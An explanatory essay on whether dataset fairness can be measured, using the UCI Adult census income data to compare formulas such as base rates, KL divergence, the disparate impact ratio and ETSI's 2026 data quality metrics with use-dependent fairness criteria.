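# Can the fairness of a dataset be defined and measured?

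## What a dataset is, and what it could mean for one to be fair

In statistics and machine learning, dataset fairness concerns whether a collection of data about people represents the groups in it justly and accurately, and whether that can be measured. This matters because machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data. A model trained on a bank's past lending decisions will repeat the patterns in those decisions, including any unfair ones. The formulas in use for fairness measure several different things and can give conflicting results for the same data, yet researchers, companies and regulators call datasets "fair", "biased" or "representative" as if fairness had a single definition.

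### The parts of a dataset

The simplest kind of dataset is a table. Each row holds one item, or record, such as a person, a loan application or a hospital visit. Each column holds a feature, a fact recorded about every item, such as age or occupation. One column usually holds the label, which is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict or is scored against. Some columns may also hold protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as sex or race, for which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern.

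Fairness researchers have relied most on a table called UCI Adult. Barry Becker extracted its records from the US Census Bureau's 1994 Current Population Survey, which is a sample survey of households, not the ten-yearly census. The University of California, Irvine has offered them publicly since 1996. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 records with 14 features, and gives the task as predicting whether a person's income is over 50,000 dollars a year. The label is the answer, and from here on a "positive" label means an income over that amount.

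*Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, includes sample rows from a dataset. One row describes a married woman of 28 from Cuba with a bachelor's degree, who works 40 hours a week in a professional job; her label is negative. Another describes an unmarried woman of 31 with a master's degree, a 50-hour week and a capital gain of 14,084 dollars; her label is positive. A model is trained on thousands of rows like these to find whatever combination of features best predicts the label.

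Adult has 32,561 records for training and 16,281 for testing. Training data are the examples a model learns from. Evaluation data (here, the test records) are examples that developers hold back from training so that they can compare the model's predictions with the recorded answers.

A fault in training data can end up in the model, whereas a fault in evaluation data makes the test results unreliable. If the test records include only a handful of people from some group, the error rate for that group will be mostly noise, and if their labels are wrong, correct predictions will be counted as errors. The worst case is a fault that both parts share. If the labels understate women's incomes throughout, a model trained on them will also underestimate women's incomes, and it will still get an excellent score because the test labels contain the same mistake. Adult's two parts come from one survey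 and one labelling rule, so this concern fully applies to it.

### Counting the men and women in Adult

The basic counts for the training part, which ETSI also gives, are simple enough to check by hand.

| | Records | Share of all records | Income above $50,000 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 21,790 | 66.9% | 6,662 | 30.6% |
| Women | 10,771 | 33.1% | 1,179 | 10.9% |
| All | 32,561 | 100% | 7,841 | 24.1% |

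The last column gives the base rate, the share of a group that has the positive label:

base rate of a group = records in the group with a positive label ÷ all records in the group

In the table, 1,179 of the 10,771 women (10.9%) have the positive label, compared with 6,662 of the 21,790 men (30.6%). Women make up a third of the records and are a little over a third as likely as men to have that label.

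Women's share of the records and their base rate are separate facts, though people often confuse them. Copying every woman's record once would bring women to 49.7% of the table but leave their base rate at 10.9%. Switching 2,114 women's labels from negative to positive would raise their base rate to the men's but leave women at 33.1% of the records. The objection that Adult has too few women therefore calls for a different repair than the objection that too few of its women are high earners, and neither repair addresses the other complaint.

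### Several questions under one word

"Is this dataset fair?" can be a question about who is in it. Answering it with a percentage requires a reference population, the people the dataset is supposed to represent. Compared with American adults, about half of whom are women, 33% looks low. But Becker kept only people over 16 with some working hours and an adjusted gross income (roughly, taxable income before the main deductions) above 100 dollars, so perhaps the right comparison is with earners, a smaller share of whom were women.

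The survey itself was meant to describe a wider population. Each record has a weight because surveys do not sample everyone at the same rate. According to the notes in Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, a copy of the dataset on a site for sharing data and models, the Census Bureau tied these weights to independent estimates of the civilian noninstitutional population, which excludes people in the armed forces or in places such as prisons and nursing homes. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), a dataset from the same survey, says that any real analysis has to use the weights, but that a classifier should not take them as a feature. The percentages above are calculated from unweighted rows, so they describe the table and only loosely describe the United States in 1994.

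The reference population can also change while the data stay the same. CDEI, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, used the Adult dataset in a worked example of checking a model for bias. It noted that men outnumber women almost two to one, that White respondents outnumber Black respondents nine to one, and that American data from 1994 would be a doubtful basis for a model used in Britain today. Counting the rows could not reveal that last problem, because it depends on how the people in the data differ from the people the model would be applied to.

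A separate question is whether the labels are accurate, and equally accurate for every group. A dataset could match the makeup of its reference population exactly and still record one group's incomes poorly.

A dataset also reflects the choices made in producing it. Somebody chose the survey, the filters, the features and the cut-off, and somebody has to decide how to handle missing values. In Adult's training set, the employment type is missing for 1,836 people, the occupation for 1,843 and the native country for 583. A researcher can delete those people, delete those columns or fill in guesses. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents software for preparing fairness datasets that offers all of these options, and each produces a slightly different version of Adult. If people in one group leave questions blank more often than people in another, the choice can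 also change each group's share of the data.

Many people who ask whether a dataset is fair want to know what will happen if someone trains or tests a model on it. That is hard to tell from the counts in the dataset. For example, a model that predicts "not above 50,000" for everybody treats men and women identically. On Adult's training records, it would be correct for 89% of the women but only 69% of the men, because a larger share of the men have incomes above 50,000. Whether that model is fair to women, unfair to men or merely useless depends on what one wanted from it, which can't be determined from the counts.

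### An error, or an accurate record?

The gap between 30.6% and 10.9% has two obvious explanations, and both could be true. Men in 1994 may really have earned more than 50,000 dollars far more often than women did, or the labels may be wrong in a way that differs by sex.

Much of the gap is probably real. The sister dataset takes its label from each person's own total income, so a spouse's earnings cannot affect it. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), Le Quy and colleagues counted 13,691 males above the line in that dataset (about 10.0% of males) and 3,711 females (about 2.5%). Both rates are much lower than in Adult, presumably because the sister dataset includes people whom Becker's filters removed, so a close comparison of the sizes of the two gaps would be misleading. The survey also found that women earned less than men even among people who had worked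 all 52 weeks of the year.

The case for error starts with what Adult's label records. According to the repository's page for the sister dataset, Adult's label came from "adjusted gross income" instead. IPUMS CPS, an archive that republishes the survey with documentation, defines this tax concept as gross income from taxable sources minus certain items, such as retirement contributions and alimony. Interviewers did not ask people for these figures directly, according to the archive's notes on the survey's tax variables. Married couples in the United States can also file their taxes jointly, so it may be unclear whose income the label describes.

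Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018), in *Bias in OLAP Queries*, encountered this while testing HypDB, a system that looks for misleading comparisons in databases. Earlier work had treated the raw gap in Adult, 30% for men against 11% for women, as evidence of discrimination. When HypDB adjusted for other attributes it had selected from the data, the rates came to 25% for men and 23% for women, and marital status accounted for most of the change. Salimi and colleagues took this as a sign of a problem with the data rather than of fairer pay in 1994. Adult has more married men than married women, marriage goes with high income, and the recorded income might be the household's rather than the individual's. They concluded that Adult "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination".

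It is hard to say how far this distorts the labels, or even in which direction. According to the documentation for the original variable, IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. If a wife earns 20,000 dollars, her husband earns 40,000, and both of their records carry the joint figure, both get the positive label, and the labels understate the real difference in pay. If only the husband's record carries it, he gets the positive label only because his wife's wages are included, and the labels exaggerate the difference. Her record may then be missing from the dataset, because Becker kept only people with an adjusted gross income above 100 dollars. That would help to explain the shortage of married women, although the filter on working hours must have removed some of them too. Not everyone accepts that there is a problem. Ding and colleagues, who rebuilt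 the data from the original census files, treat the label as individual income.

People also misreport their income. The Census Bureau (2018) described a comparison of answers to the same survey series with tax filings. Where a wife earned more than her husband, the husband's reported earnings were 2.9 percentage points higher in the survey than in the filings. Errors in recorded income can therefore differ by sex, but an error of that size could change the labels only of people already close to the income threshold, which is nowhere near enough to produce a gap of almost twenty points. Finding out how many of Adult's labels are wrong would require outside records such as tax data, which, as ETSI notes, public datasets rarely come with.

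Even if every label were correct, it would remain an open question whether the pay gap in the data is a flaw. A sociologist who studies the gap needs it in the data and would call a version without it a falsification. An employer who used the same labels to predict what salary an applicant "should" have would be carrying the pay of 1994 forward into new decisions. Neither is mistaken about what the table contains, so more accurate records would not be enough to settle the question.

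### Where to draw the line

The base rates depend on the choice of 50,000 dollars as the threshold. Nearly everyone would be positive at a threshold of zero, and almost nobody would be at ten million. In either case, the gap between men and women would almost disappear without any change in their incomes. The twenty-point gap therefore results from both unequal incomes and the choice of threshold.

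This was one of the main complaints about Adult in *Retiring Adult* (2021), in which Ding and colleagues set out to replace it with newer census datasets. They found that 50,000 dollars was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Few members of those groups therefore had the positive label, so a model could get most of them right by always predicting the negative one. The measured accuracy and fairness of models also changed considerably with the threshold. This is a serious problem because, by their account, hundreds of papers had used Adult to develop and compare methods for making models fairer. In 2025, Simson and colleagues were still complaining that the field relied on Adult and a few other datasets with well-known defects.

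People who agree on all of these counts still disagree about whether Adult is fair and what would show it. The simplest view is that fairness is a property anyone can calculate from the records with a published formula, without knowing what the data are for. Others reply that a dataset is fair or unfair only for a particular use, so Adult might suit the sociologist but not the employer. A third group looks at the processes in society and in data collection that produced the numbers, since the same gap can come from discrimination, a filter or a tax form. For those who treat fairness as a measurement problem, the first step is to define the quality in question and provide evidence that a given number captures it. Some critics hold that no number can measure certain kinds of fairness, such as whether people had a say in how the data describe them.

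## The view that fairness can be calculated from the data alone

People who hold this view think a published formula is enough to find the fairness of a dataset. Two people who run the formula on the same file get the same number, whatever they think of the file or plan to do with it. They use dataset measures, which are numbers computed from a dataset before any model is trained on it.

### Why measure the data first

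Much of this view's appeal is practical. Training a large model is expensive, and a developer who discovers a fault afterwards may have to train it again, whereas counting the groups in a table takes seconds. Many people who need to assess a dataset also have no model to test. A hospital deciding whether to buy patient records has only the records, and an auditor may be allowed to inspect a company's data but not its software.

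In *Measuring Data*, Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022) made the general case for measuring datasets, which they compared to measuring an object's height, width or volume. They defined a data measurement as one that quantifies a characteristic of the data, is derived from the data's own composition, and is based on units such as words or images. They worried that training sets had grown so large that developers knew very little about them. Many measurements run quickly and automatically, so developers can repeat them on each new batch during collection and stop using a source that is shifting the dataset in the wrong direction. They can later use the same measurements to document the finished dataset and compare it with others.

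Another advantage of calculating fairness from the data is that people with different politics can agree on the number. A buyer and a seller who may never agree on whether the pay gap in Adult is a flaw can still quickly confirm that 10.9% of the women have the positive label. ETSI made a similar argument when it announced its metrics in 2026. Diego Lopez, who chairs the committee responsible, said that they provide "a common language for assessing data quality". ETSI expects dataset owners to score their own data and publish the results, and the project team built an open-source tool for this. On this view, the scores are useful whether or not they predict a trained model's behaviour, just as the nutrition figures on a food packet are useful without predicting any particular shopper's health.

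### Measuring who is in the data

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, sorted 17 dataset measures into two families. Measures of "representational bias" concern how many people from each group are in the data, so they need only the protected attribute. Measures of "stereotypical bias" concern the link between group and label, such as a surplus of women among photographed faces labelled "happy". A dataset can score well on one kind and badly on the other.

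The crudest measure of who is present is coverage:

coverage = categories present in the dataset ÷ categories in the target list

In an example from ETSI, a retailer operates in ten regions but has sales data from only eight, so coverage is 80%. One record is enough for a category to count as present, which means that coverage catches a missing group but not a tiny one. Ecologists, who have long had to put numbers on the diversity of species, take the sizes of groups into account with a formula that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues borrowed:

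effective number of groups = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is a group's share of the records, Σ sums over all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. Two groups of equal size give exactly 2, and the result falls towards 1 as one group's share approaches 100%. The men and women in Adult give 1.89. A table containing only White and Black people, in a ratio of nine to one, would give 1.38, although its coverage of the two groups would be 100%.

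The effective number is a measure of balance, and it involves no reference population. Anybody who cares about representativeness needs a comparison with one, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p ln(p ÷ q)

Here q is the group's share of the reference population. The divergence is zero when all the shares match and has no upper limit. Suppose the reference population for Adult is half women. The women's term is 0.331 × ln(0.331 ÷ 0.5), or −0.137, and the men's is 0.669 × ln(0.669 ÷ 0.5), or 0.195. The total is 0.058. If the reference population were 45% women instead, the total would be 0.029, so a change of five percentage points in the reference halves the score.

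The divergence can also be small when a dataset omits a group entirely, because a group with no records adds nothing directly to the sum. If a dataset omits a group that makes up 1% of the population and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is only 0.01, far below Adult's 0.058. Coverage would reveal the omission, which is a good reason to report both measures.

### Measuring how labels differ between groups

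The plainest measure of the link between group and label is a subtraction:

difference in base rates = reference group's base rate − protected group's base rate

For Adult, with men as the reference group, the difference is 19.6 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio uses division instead:

disparate impact ratio = protected group's rate of favourable outcomes ÷ reference group's rate

If a high income is the favourable outcome, Adult's ratio is 10.9% ÷ 30.6%, or 0.36. People commonly compare this ratio with a threshold of 0.8, which comes from American employment law. According to *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009), a panel of 32 professionals drew up the rule in 1971 for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, which published it in October 1972. Federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines.

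The federal version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), applies to selection rates, such as the share of applicants whom an employer hires. If the rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, but an employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity. Computer scientists later applied the ratio well beyond hiring. Watkins and Chen (2024) traced its spread through fairness toolkits as a metric called "disparate impact", and Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, noted that many efforts to make models fair cite the rule as a measure of legal compliance.

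The threshold is an awkward fit for Adult because it is a rule of thumb for judging one employer's choices, and no employer selected the people in the table for incomes above 50,000 dollars. Their incomes came from thousands of employers and also depended on investments, working hours and family circumstances, so the 0.36 is a measure of outcomes across a whole economy.

Ratios can also exaggerate small gaps. If an employer hires 1% of women and 2% of men, the ratio is 0.5, although the rates are only one point apart. Because of doubts about the ratio at low rates, the US agency that polices discrimination by federal contractors announced in 2020 that it would not treat differences in selection rates below 3% as practically significant (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2024, *A Principled Approach for a New Bias Measure*).

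Scarone and colleagues had a further complaint, which was that a ratio of 0.36 is hard to translate into actual records. They proposed a measure that is easier to interpret:

uniform bias = 1 − (protected group's base rate ÷ base rate of the whole dataset)

Adult scores 0.55. For women to have the same base rate as the whole table, 2,594 of them would need the positive label, but only 1,179 have it, or 45% of that number. The calculation keeps the total number of positive labels fixed, so the repair would give women 1,415 more and men 1,415 fewer. Being able to convert the score directly into a repair is an advantage of this approach, at least for people who agree that the repair is desirable.

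Differences and ratios compare two groups at a time. Mutual information can handle any number of groups and labels:

mutual information = Σ p(g, y) ln[p(g, y) ÷ (p(g) × p(y))]

For each combination of a group g and a label y, the formula compares the actual share of records, p(g, y), with the share expected if group and label were unrelated. Women with the positive label are 3.6% of Adult's records, against an expected 8.0%. Adding up the four combinations of sex and label gives 0.026, where zero would mean no link. The label's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.552, so learning a person's sex removes just under 5% of that uncertainty. The 5% figure seems much milder than the ratio of 0.36, though both come from the same four counts.

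None of these formulas deals with whether the labels are true. For that, ETSI uses a comparison with a gold standard, a set of answers that experts have validated:

label accuracy = labels that match the gold standard ÷ labels checked

In its example, an auditor checks ten labelled objects in a dataset for self-driving cars, finds that seven are correct and reports 70% accuracy. But a single figure for the whole dataset is not enough to detect label bias, which is a difference between groups. In a table with Adult's mix of men and women, an accuracy of 95% could mean 100% for the men and 85% for the women. Checking each group separately would solve this, provided a gold standard exists.

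### ETSI's scores for Adult

ETSI's report TR 104 180, published in May 2026, is the most ambitious recent attempt to turn such formulas into a common system. It defines 18 data quality metrics and tries them on two public datasets. One contains readings from simulated jet engines, and the other is Adult, for which ETSI used eight of the metrics. ETSI wants to develop the definitions into a formal specification, but the report is not a binding standard or one of the harmonised standards that support European law.

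| Metric | What ETSI checked in Adult | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Cells with no missing value | 99.1% |
| Uniqueness | Records that do not duplicate another | 99.93% |
| Consistency | Two rules, on marriage and on work under the age of 17 | 100% |
| Anonymity | Smallest group sharing an age, race, sex and native country | 1 person |
| Representation bias | Women's rate of high income ÷ men's rate | 0.36 |
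| Label quality | Income labels of people with capital gains above $50,000 | 100% |
| Confidentiality | Masking or encryption of sensitive fields | 0% |
| Coverage | Racial categories present | 5 of 5, or 100% |

The announcement classifies three of the 18 metrics as measures of fairness: representation bias, label quality and measurement bias. Measurement bias is the average gap between recorded and true values, and ETSI did not calculate it for Adult.

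The score for representation bias is the one most likely to mislead. ETSI used this metric to assess whether specific races or genders were under-represented or over-represented, but calculated it as the disparate impact ratio, using each group's rate of high income. Women's share of the records does not affect this ratio. Deleting 90% of the women at random would reduce them to under 5% of the table and leave the ratio at about 0.36. Scarone and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with a series of constructed tables of 1,000 people each, in which the ratio stays at 0.8 while the protected group shrinks from 990 members to 10.

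The example that accompanies ETSI's definition has the same problem. A hiring tool screens 200 applicants, 100 from each of two areas, and picks 80 from one and 56 from the other. The ratio is 0.70, and ETSI concludes that the result shows representational bias, although the two groups are the same size. The confusion seems to start with the definition, which puts disproportionate representation, inaccurate outcomes and unfair treatment under one name, while the formula measures only unequal outcomes.

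This matters because people repeat such scores without the formulas. ETSI called the 0.36 score "a clear numerical indicator of social fairness issues". Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reported the result on a security news site as a gender gap and a warning sign for bias. That is a reasonable summary of the base rates, but a reader could easily miss the separate complaint that women make up only a third of the records.

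For the coverage score, ETSI asked whether Adult sufficiently covers the entire US population, and answered by counting racial categories. It assumed that the target list was the five major categories of the 1990 census. These are also the five values in Adult's race column, so the score was almost certain to be 100%. Adding a sixth category to the target list, for people who report more than one race, would have lowered the score to 83%. With either list, one person would have been enough for a category to count as covered. None of the eight scores measures whether Adult has too few women, or too few Black people, for any purpose.

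The label check is narrower still. Adult has no gold standard, so ETSI used a rule of logic instead: anyone with a capital gain above 50,000 dollars must have a total income above 50,000 dollars. All 153 people with gains that large had the positive label, so the score was 100%. They make up fewer than one in 200 of the 32,561 training records and include none of the 24,720 negative labels, so the score would be 100% even if every other label were wrong. The check also could not detect the problem with joint tax returns that Salimi and colleagues raised.

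These problems need not worry a defender of dataset measures much, because they can be fixed without changing the formulas. ETSI named one measure badly and applied two others too broadly. A second edition could rename the ratio, add a divergence and report the number of labels checked beside the label score.

### Scoring the datasets that test language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, measured representation and outcomes separately. They surveyed the datasets that researchers use to test language models for bias and defined four ways such a dataset can itself be biased, each with a formula. Representativeness bias is the dataset's Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference population. Stereotype leakage is the mutual information between words for groups and words for traits or roles, based on how often they occur near each other.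 Differential metric bias is the gap between groups in the average score from an automatic rating tool, such as a toxicity rater. Annotation bias is the largest gap between any two groups in the average label.

With yes-or-no labels, that formula for annotation bias is the difference in base rates. Applied to Adult, it would give an annotation bias of 0.196, even though nothing in the calculation shows that anyone was mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues' verbal definition is more careful. It describes annotation bias as different labels for equivalent content. Their example is a collection of tweets in which crowdworkers marked posts in African-American English as "offensive" nearly twice as often as posts in Standard American English with parallel meanings. The example is persuasive because the meanings are parallel. Somebody had to judge the tweets equivalent before the gap in labels could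 count as bias, and the formula does not include that judgement.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis of WinoBias raises a different difficulty. WinoBias is a set of 3,160 sentences that test whether a program relies on stereotypes when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. In one, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients. The sentences draw equally on 40 occupations, so each has a 2.5% share. In the US labour statistics used for comparison, teachers have a 6.9% share and nurses 5.17%. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.1603, which the survey describes as a significant representativeness bias.

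WinoBias represents occupations equally by design, so that common jobs don't dominate the results, and according to the survey this makes the dataset better for testing fairness. The 0.1603 is a good measure of the distance between WinoBias and the American workforce, but calling that distance a bias wrongly assumes that this dataset's sentences should resemble the workforce.

The measure of stereotype leakage makes the opposite error, missing stereotypes that are present. Every occupation in WinoBias appears equally often with male and female pronouns, so the measured association between occupation and gender is zero. Yet half of the sentences follow a stereotype by design, through the person the pronoun refers to, and a count of words that occur together can't detect this. The stereotyping does no harm in WinoBias, where those sentences are meant to be compared with their opposites, but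 a training set with the same pattern and no such opposites could also score zero and appear free of stereotypes.

### What the formulas need from outside

The main objection to this view is that nobody can run these formulas on the data alone. Coverage requires a target list and divergence requires a reference population, neither of which is in the file. The disparate impact ratio requires a decision about which outcome is favourable. If a government used Adult's labels to give a subsidy to people with lower incomes, the negative label would be the favourable one. In Adult, 89% of women and 69% of men have that label, so the ratio would be 1.28 and the dataset would pass the 0.8 test.

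The thresholds for judging a measurement also come from outside the data. Adult's 0.36 is less than half of what the four-fifths rule requires, which looks like a drastic failure. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also list Cramér's V, which measures the link between group and label on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the actual number of people in each combination with the number expected if the two were unrelated. Adult's value for sex and income is 0.22, a medium association by the conventional cut-offs they cite. These two judgements rest on the conventions of American labour lawyers and of statisticians, and the table provides no way to choose between them.

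Scarone and colleagues wanted a measure that depends only on the table, but their measure requires the analyst to make an explicit judgement from outside it. Under their basic definition, a dataset is unbiased if the protected group's base rate equals the overall one. But on a university entrance test with a strong emphasis on mathematics, one might expect arts students to succeed at only a quarter of the overall rate. To allow for such cases, they let the analyst choose a constant, C, for the ratio between the two rates that would count as unbiased. Adult has a large bias against women when C is 1 and none when C is 0.45. Two analysts who disagree about whether pay in 1994 was fair can therefore use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

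Defenders can answer part of this by separating measurement from judgement. Adult's ratio of women's to men's high-income rates is 0.36 whatever threshold people set for fairness, and it helps to settle that measurement before arguing about the judgement. This seems right for differences and ratios, once people agree which outcome to compare. It works less well for divergence, because the formula includes a reference population and choosing a different one changes the result.

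To address that problem, they propose recording the choices alongside the score. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that many measurements depend on an outside source, and that scores are directly comparable only when they use the same one. They also warned that numbers without context can give subjective evaluations an "undeserved veneer of objectivity". They proposed stating the definitions and assumptions in a datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset and describes its origins and contents. ETSI similarly proposed that organisations keep a "Quality Context" for their data, made up of metadata, thresholds suited to the field, business rules and system logs, in a standard, machine-readable form.

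Recording the reference population is an improvement on reporting a score alone. An auditor could reproduce Adult's divergence of 0.058, or substitute a better population and see how much the result changes. People would also be able to dispute assumptions that were previously hidden. But the record doesn't establish which reference population is the right one, and two sellers might each honestly record the one that makes their own data look best.

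The lack of true labels is harder to deal with. ETSI could report 100% accuracy for its jet-engine data because it knew the physical range the readings should fall in. It admits that calculating true accuracy is often impossible for demographic data. For Adult, context cannot replace the missing tax records. At most, it could make clear that nobody has checked the other 32,408 labels.

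## The view that a dataset is fair only for a particular use

The formulas in the last section all need somebody to supply a purpose from outside the data. People who hold this second view expect that, because they think only decisions can be fair or unfair. Adult itself makes no decisions, but an employer who used it to set salaries could wrong a great many women. On this view, the question of whether Adult is fair is incomplete until someone specifies a use.

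*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), an early source of the idea, based fairness on how similar two people are for the task at hand. Two people who are equally likely to repay a loan are alike to a lender, but a hospital may have good reason to treat them differently.

### A definition with four blanks

A formal version of the view looks like this:

dataset D is fair for learner L under criterion C if the model that L produces from D meets C in the population where people use the model

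The learner is the whole training method, including the algorithm, its settings and the columns it may use. The criterion is a test of the model's decisions. The population can differ from the people in the data, so a model trained on Adult and used in Britain today would have to pass the test on British applicants. On this view, nobody can check a claim that a dataset is fair until all four blanks are filled in.

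The definition is too easy to satisfy, because a learner that gives everybody the same prediction would make any dataset fair under three of the four criteria below. The definition must therefore also require a minimum accuracy. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar condition, which requires the data to allow at least one model that keeps both its errors and its unfairness below set limits.

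Those limits also depend on the use. Boris Ruf, a data scientist at the insurer AXA, says in the *Communications of the ACM* article "Finding the Fairness in AI" that the best choice "always depends on the context of the application". A model that helps treat patients might need a stricter limit than one that recommends films.

### Four criteria for a decision

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria that compare groups. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), reduces them to three basic ones. In the formulas below, P(x | y) means the share of people with y who also have x.

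Independence requires the model to favour every group at the same rate:

P(positive prediction | group a) = P(positive prediction | group b)

Under independence, an employer who hires 20% of the men who apply must also hire 20% of the women. An auditor can easily check this with only the decisions and each applicant's group, without knowing who could do the job. But the rule is also easy to abuse. An employer could choose carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, hire 20% of each, and later point to the women's poorer work as a reason to hire fewer of them.

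Independence also rules out perfect accuracy wherever base rates differ. A model that got every record in Adult right would give a positive prediction to 30.6% of the men and 10.9% of the women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought that one could hardly call a perfect predictor discriminatory, and proposed a criterion that allows it. This is separation, which they called equalized odds:

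P(positive prediction | true outcome y, group a) = P(positive prediction | true outcome y, group b)

The equation has to hold both for people whose true outcome is positive and for those whose true outcome is negative. If the employer hires 75% of the men who would do the job well, it must hire 75% of the women who would, and it must also hire equal shares of the men and women who would do it badly. Hardt and colleagues offered a weaker version, equal opportunity, that applies only to the people who would do the job well.

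Measuring separation requires much more data. An auditor needs the true outcome for everyone, including rejected applicants, whose work the employer never saw. The dataset must also include enough people with each outcome in each group. A hiring rate measured on 50 well-qualified women has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that the usual fixed thresholds often mistake noise for disparities in small groups and miss real disparities in larger ones.

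Sufficiency reverses the order. It starts from the prediction and compares what turned out to be true:

P(positive outcome | prediction r, group a) = P(positive outcome | prediction r, group b)

Under sufficiency, if 80% of the men who score 7 out of 10 turn out to be good at the job, then 80% of the women who score 7 must be too. Checking this requires true outcomes for people at every score in every group. A model trained for accuracy often satisfies sufficiency without any special effort. *Classification* describes an ordinary model trained on newer census income data from California, Texas and Florida, whose scores meant nearly the same thing for men and women, and for the three largest racial groups. Training for accuracy generally doesn't produce sufficiency if the model has no way to tell which group a person belongs to, so the dataset also needs columns that provide this information.

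When base rates differ between groups, a model can meet two of these three criteria at once only in special cases, so a dataset that is fair under one criterion will usually be unfair under another.

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, compares people instead of groups. For a yes-or-no decision it requires, for every two people x and y:

|P(positive decision for x) − P(positive decision for y)| ≤ d(x, y)

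Here d is a number from 0 to 1 for how different two people are with respect to the task. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of getting the job may differ by at most five percentage points. No dataset contains d, so somebody has to decide how far apart two applicants are if one has a better degree and the other has worked for ten years longer, and the answer for a hospital job may be wrong for a bank job. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. They acknowledged that obtaining it was among the most challenging parts of their scheme.

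### One dataset, two learners

A small invented dataset shows why the definition should include the learner. It has 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, each with a high or low test score. A positive label goes with a high score in group A and with a low score in group B.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 people, all positive | 450 people, all negative |
| Group B | 50 people, all negative | 50 people, all positive |

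The first learner is given only the score. Among the 500 people with high scores, 450 are positive, so it predicts "positive" for all of them, and it likewise predicts "negative" for everyone with a low score. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B. The second learner is given both the score and the group, so it learns each group's pattern and makes no errors.

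The same data are therefore unfair for one learner and fair for the other. Whether they are unfair for the first learner also depends on the criterion. Its model accepts exactly half of each group, so it satisfies independence. But it accepts every qualified person in group A and no qualified person in group B, so it fails separation as badly as a model can, and it fails sufficiency just as badly.

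The measures of group and label from the last section do not detect this. Both groups have a base rate of 50%, so the disparate impact ratio is a perfect 1 and the mutual information between group and label is zero. The balance does look wrong, and a developer might try to fix it by copying group B's records until there are 900. High scores would then belong to 450 positive people and 450 negative ones, and the first learner could learn nothing from them, because extra rows cannot replace the column it lacks. It could keep its old rule and fail group B, reverse the rule and fail group A, or ignore the score and be right about half of each group. Ignoring the score satisfies separation, but only because it makes the model useless.

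Even having the column may not be enough. Some simple models add a fixed number of points for a high score and another for belonging to a group. The best such model would still be wrong about half of group B, because it cannot count a high score in favour of people in one group and against people in the other.

Patterns like this can be realistic. Dwork and colleagues described a minority culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented students into finance, while the majority does the opposite. A recruiter who knows only the majority's habits will pick the wrong people from the minority, even when hiring equal shares of both groups. Letting the learner see each person's group fixes the problem in the example, but may be illegal for a real employer. A learner without the group column can sometimes infer the group from other columns, such as a long browsing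 history, and so behave like the second learner anyway.

In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) tested seven models that recognise facial expressions and found that the amount of bias varied with the model's design.

### Can anyone make data safe for every use?

A defender of data-only measures could reasonably reply that someone might be able to clean the columns so thoroughly that no learner could misuse them, whatever the task. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a certificate along these lines. They reasoned that if nobody can tell men from women by the other columns, nobody can use those columns to favour men. They measured this with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates for men and for women when someone tries to predict each person's sex. Random guessing gives 50%.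 A dataset is "ε-fair" if every method of predicting sex has a balanced error rate above ε. Adult would do badly because its column on family relationships has entries such as "Husband" and "Wife".

The certificate is ambitious because it is meant to cover any algorithm and any outcome that someone might predict from the columns. But the error it requires depends on the use. To guarantee a disparate impact ratio above 0.8, the balanced error must exceed

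1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the protected group that the decision-maker selects. For an employer who hires 40% of the women, that is 45%. For one who hires 4%, it is 49.5%, so sex must be almost impossible to guess. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) includes a proof that a high balanced error for a particular classifier does not, by itself, rule out disparate impact. Suppose an employer hires one man in a thousand and no women. Guessing that the people hired are men and everyone else is a woman has a balanced error of 49.95%, yet the disparate impact ratio is zero.

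The certificate also covers only a form of independence. In the invented dataset, half of each group has a high score, so the score doesn't help anyone guess the group. A version with the score as its only feature would earn the best possible certificate, even though the first learner got everybody in group B wrong when trained on that version.

Lechner and colleagues proved that this kind of guarantee cannot hold for every later task. They asked whether a set of features, meaning the information a learner receives about each person, could make every model built on it fair.

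Their first result is that any rule that accepts some people and rejects others can violate independence when the population changes. There will always be people in one group whom the rule accepts and people in the other whom it rejects. If a population consists of these two sets of people in equal numbers, the rule accepts 100% of one group and 0% of the other. Only features that force the same decision on everybody could prevent this.

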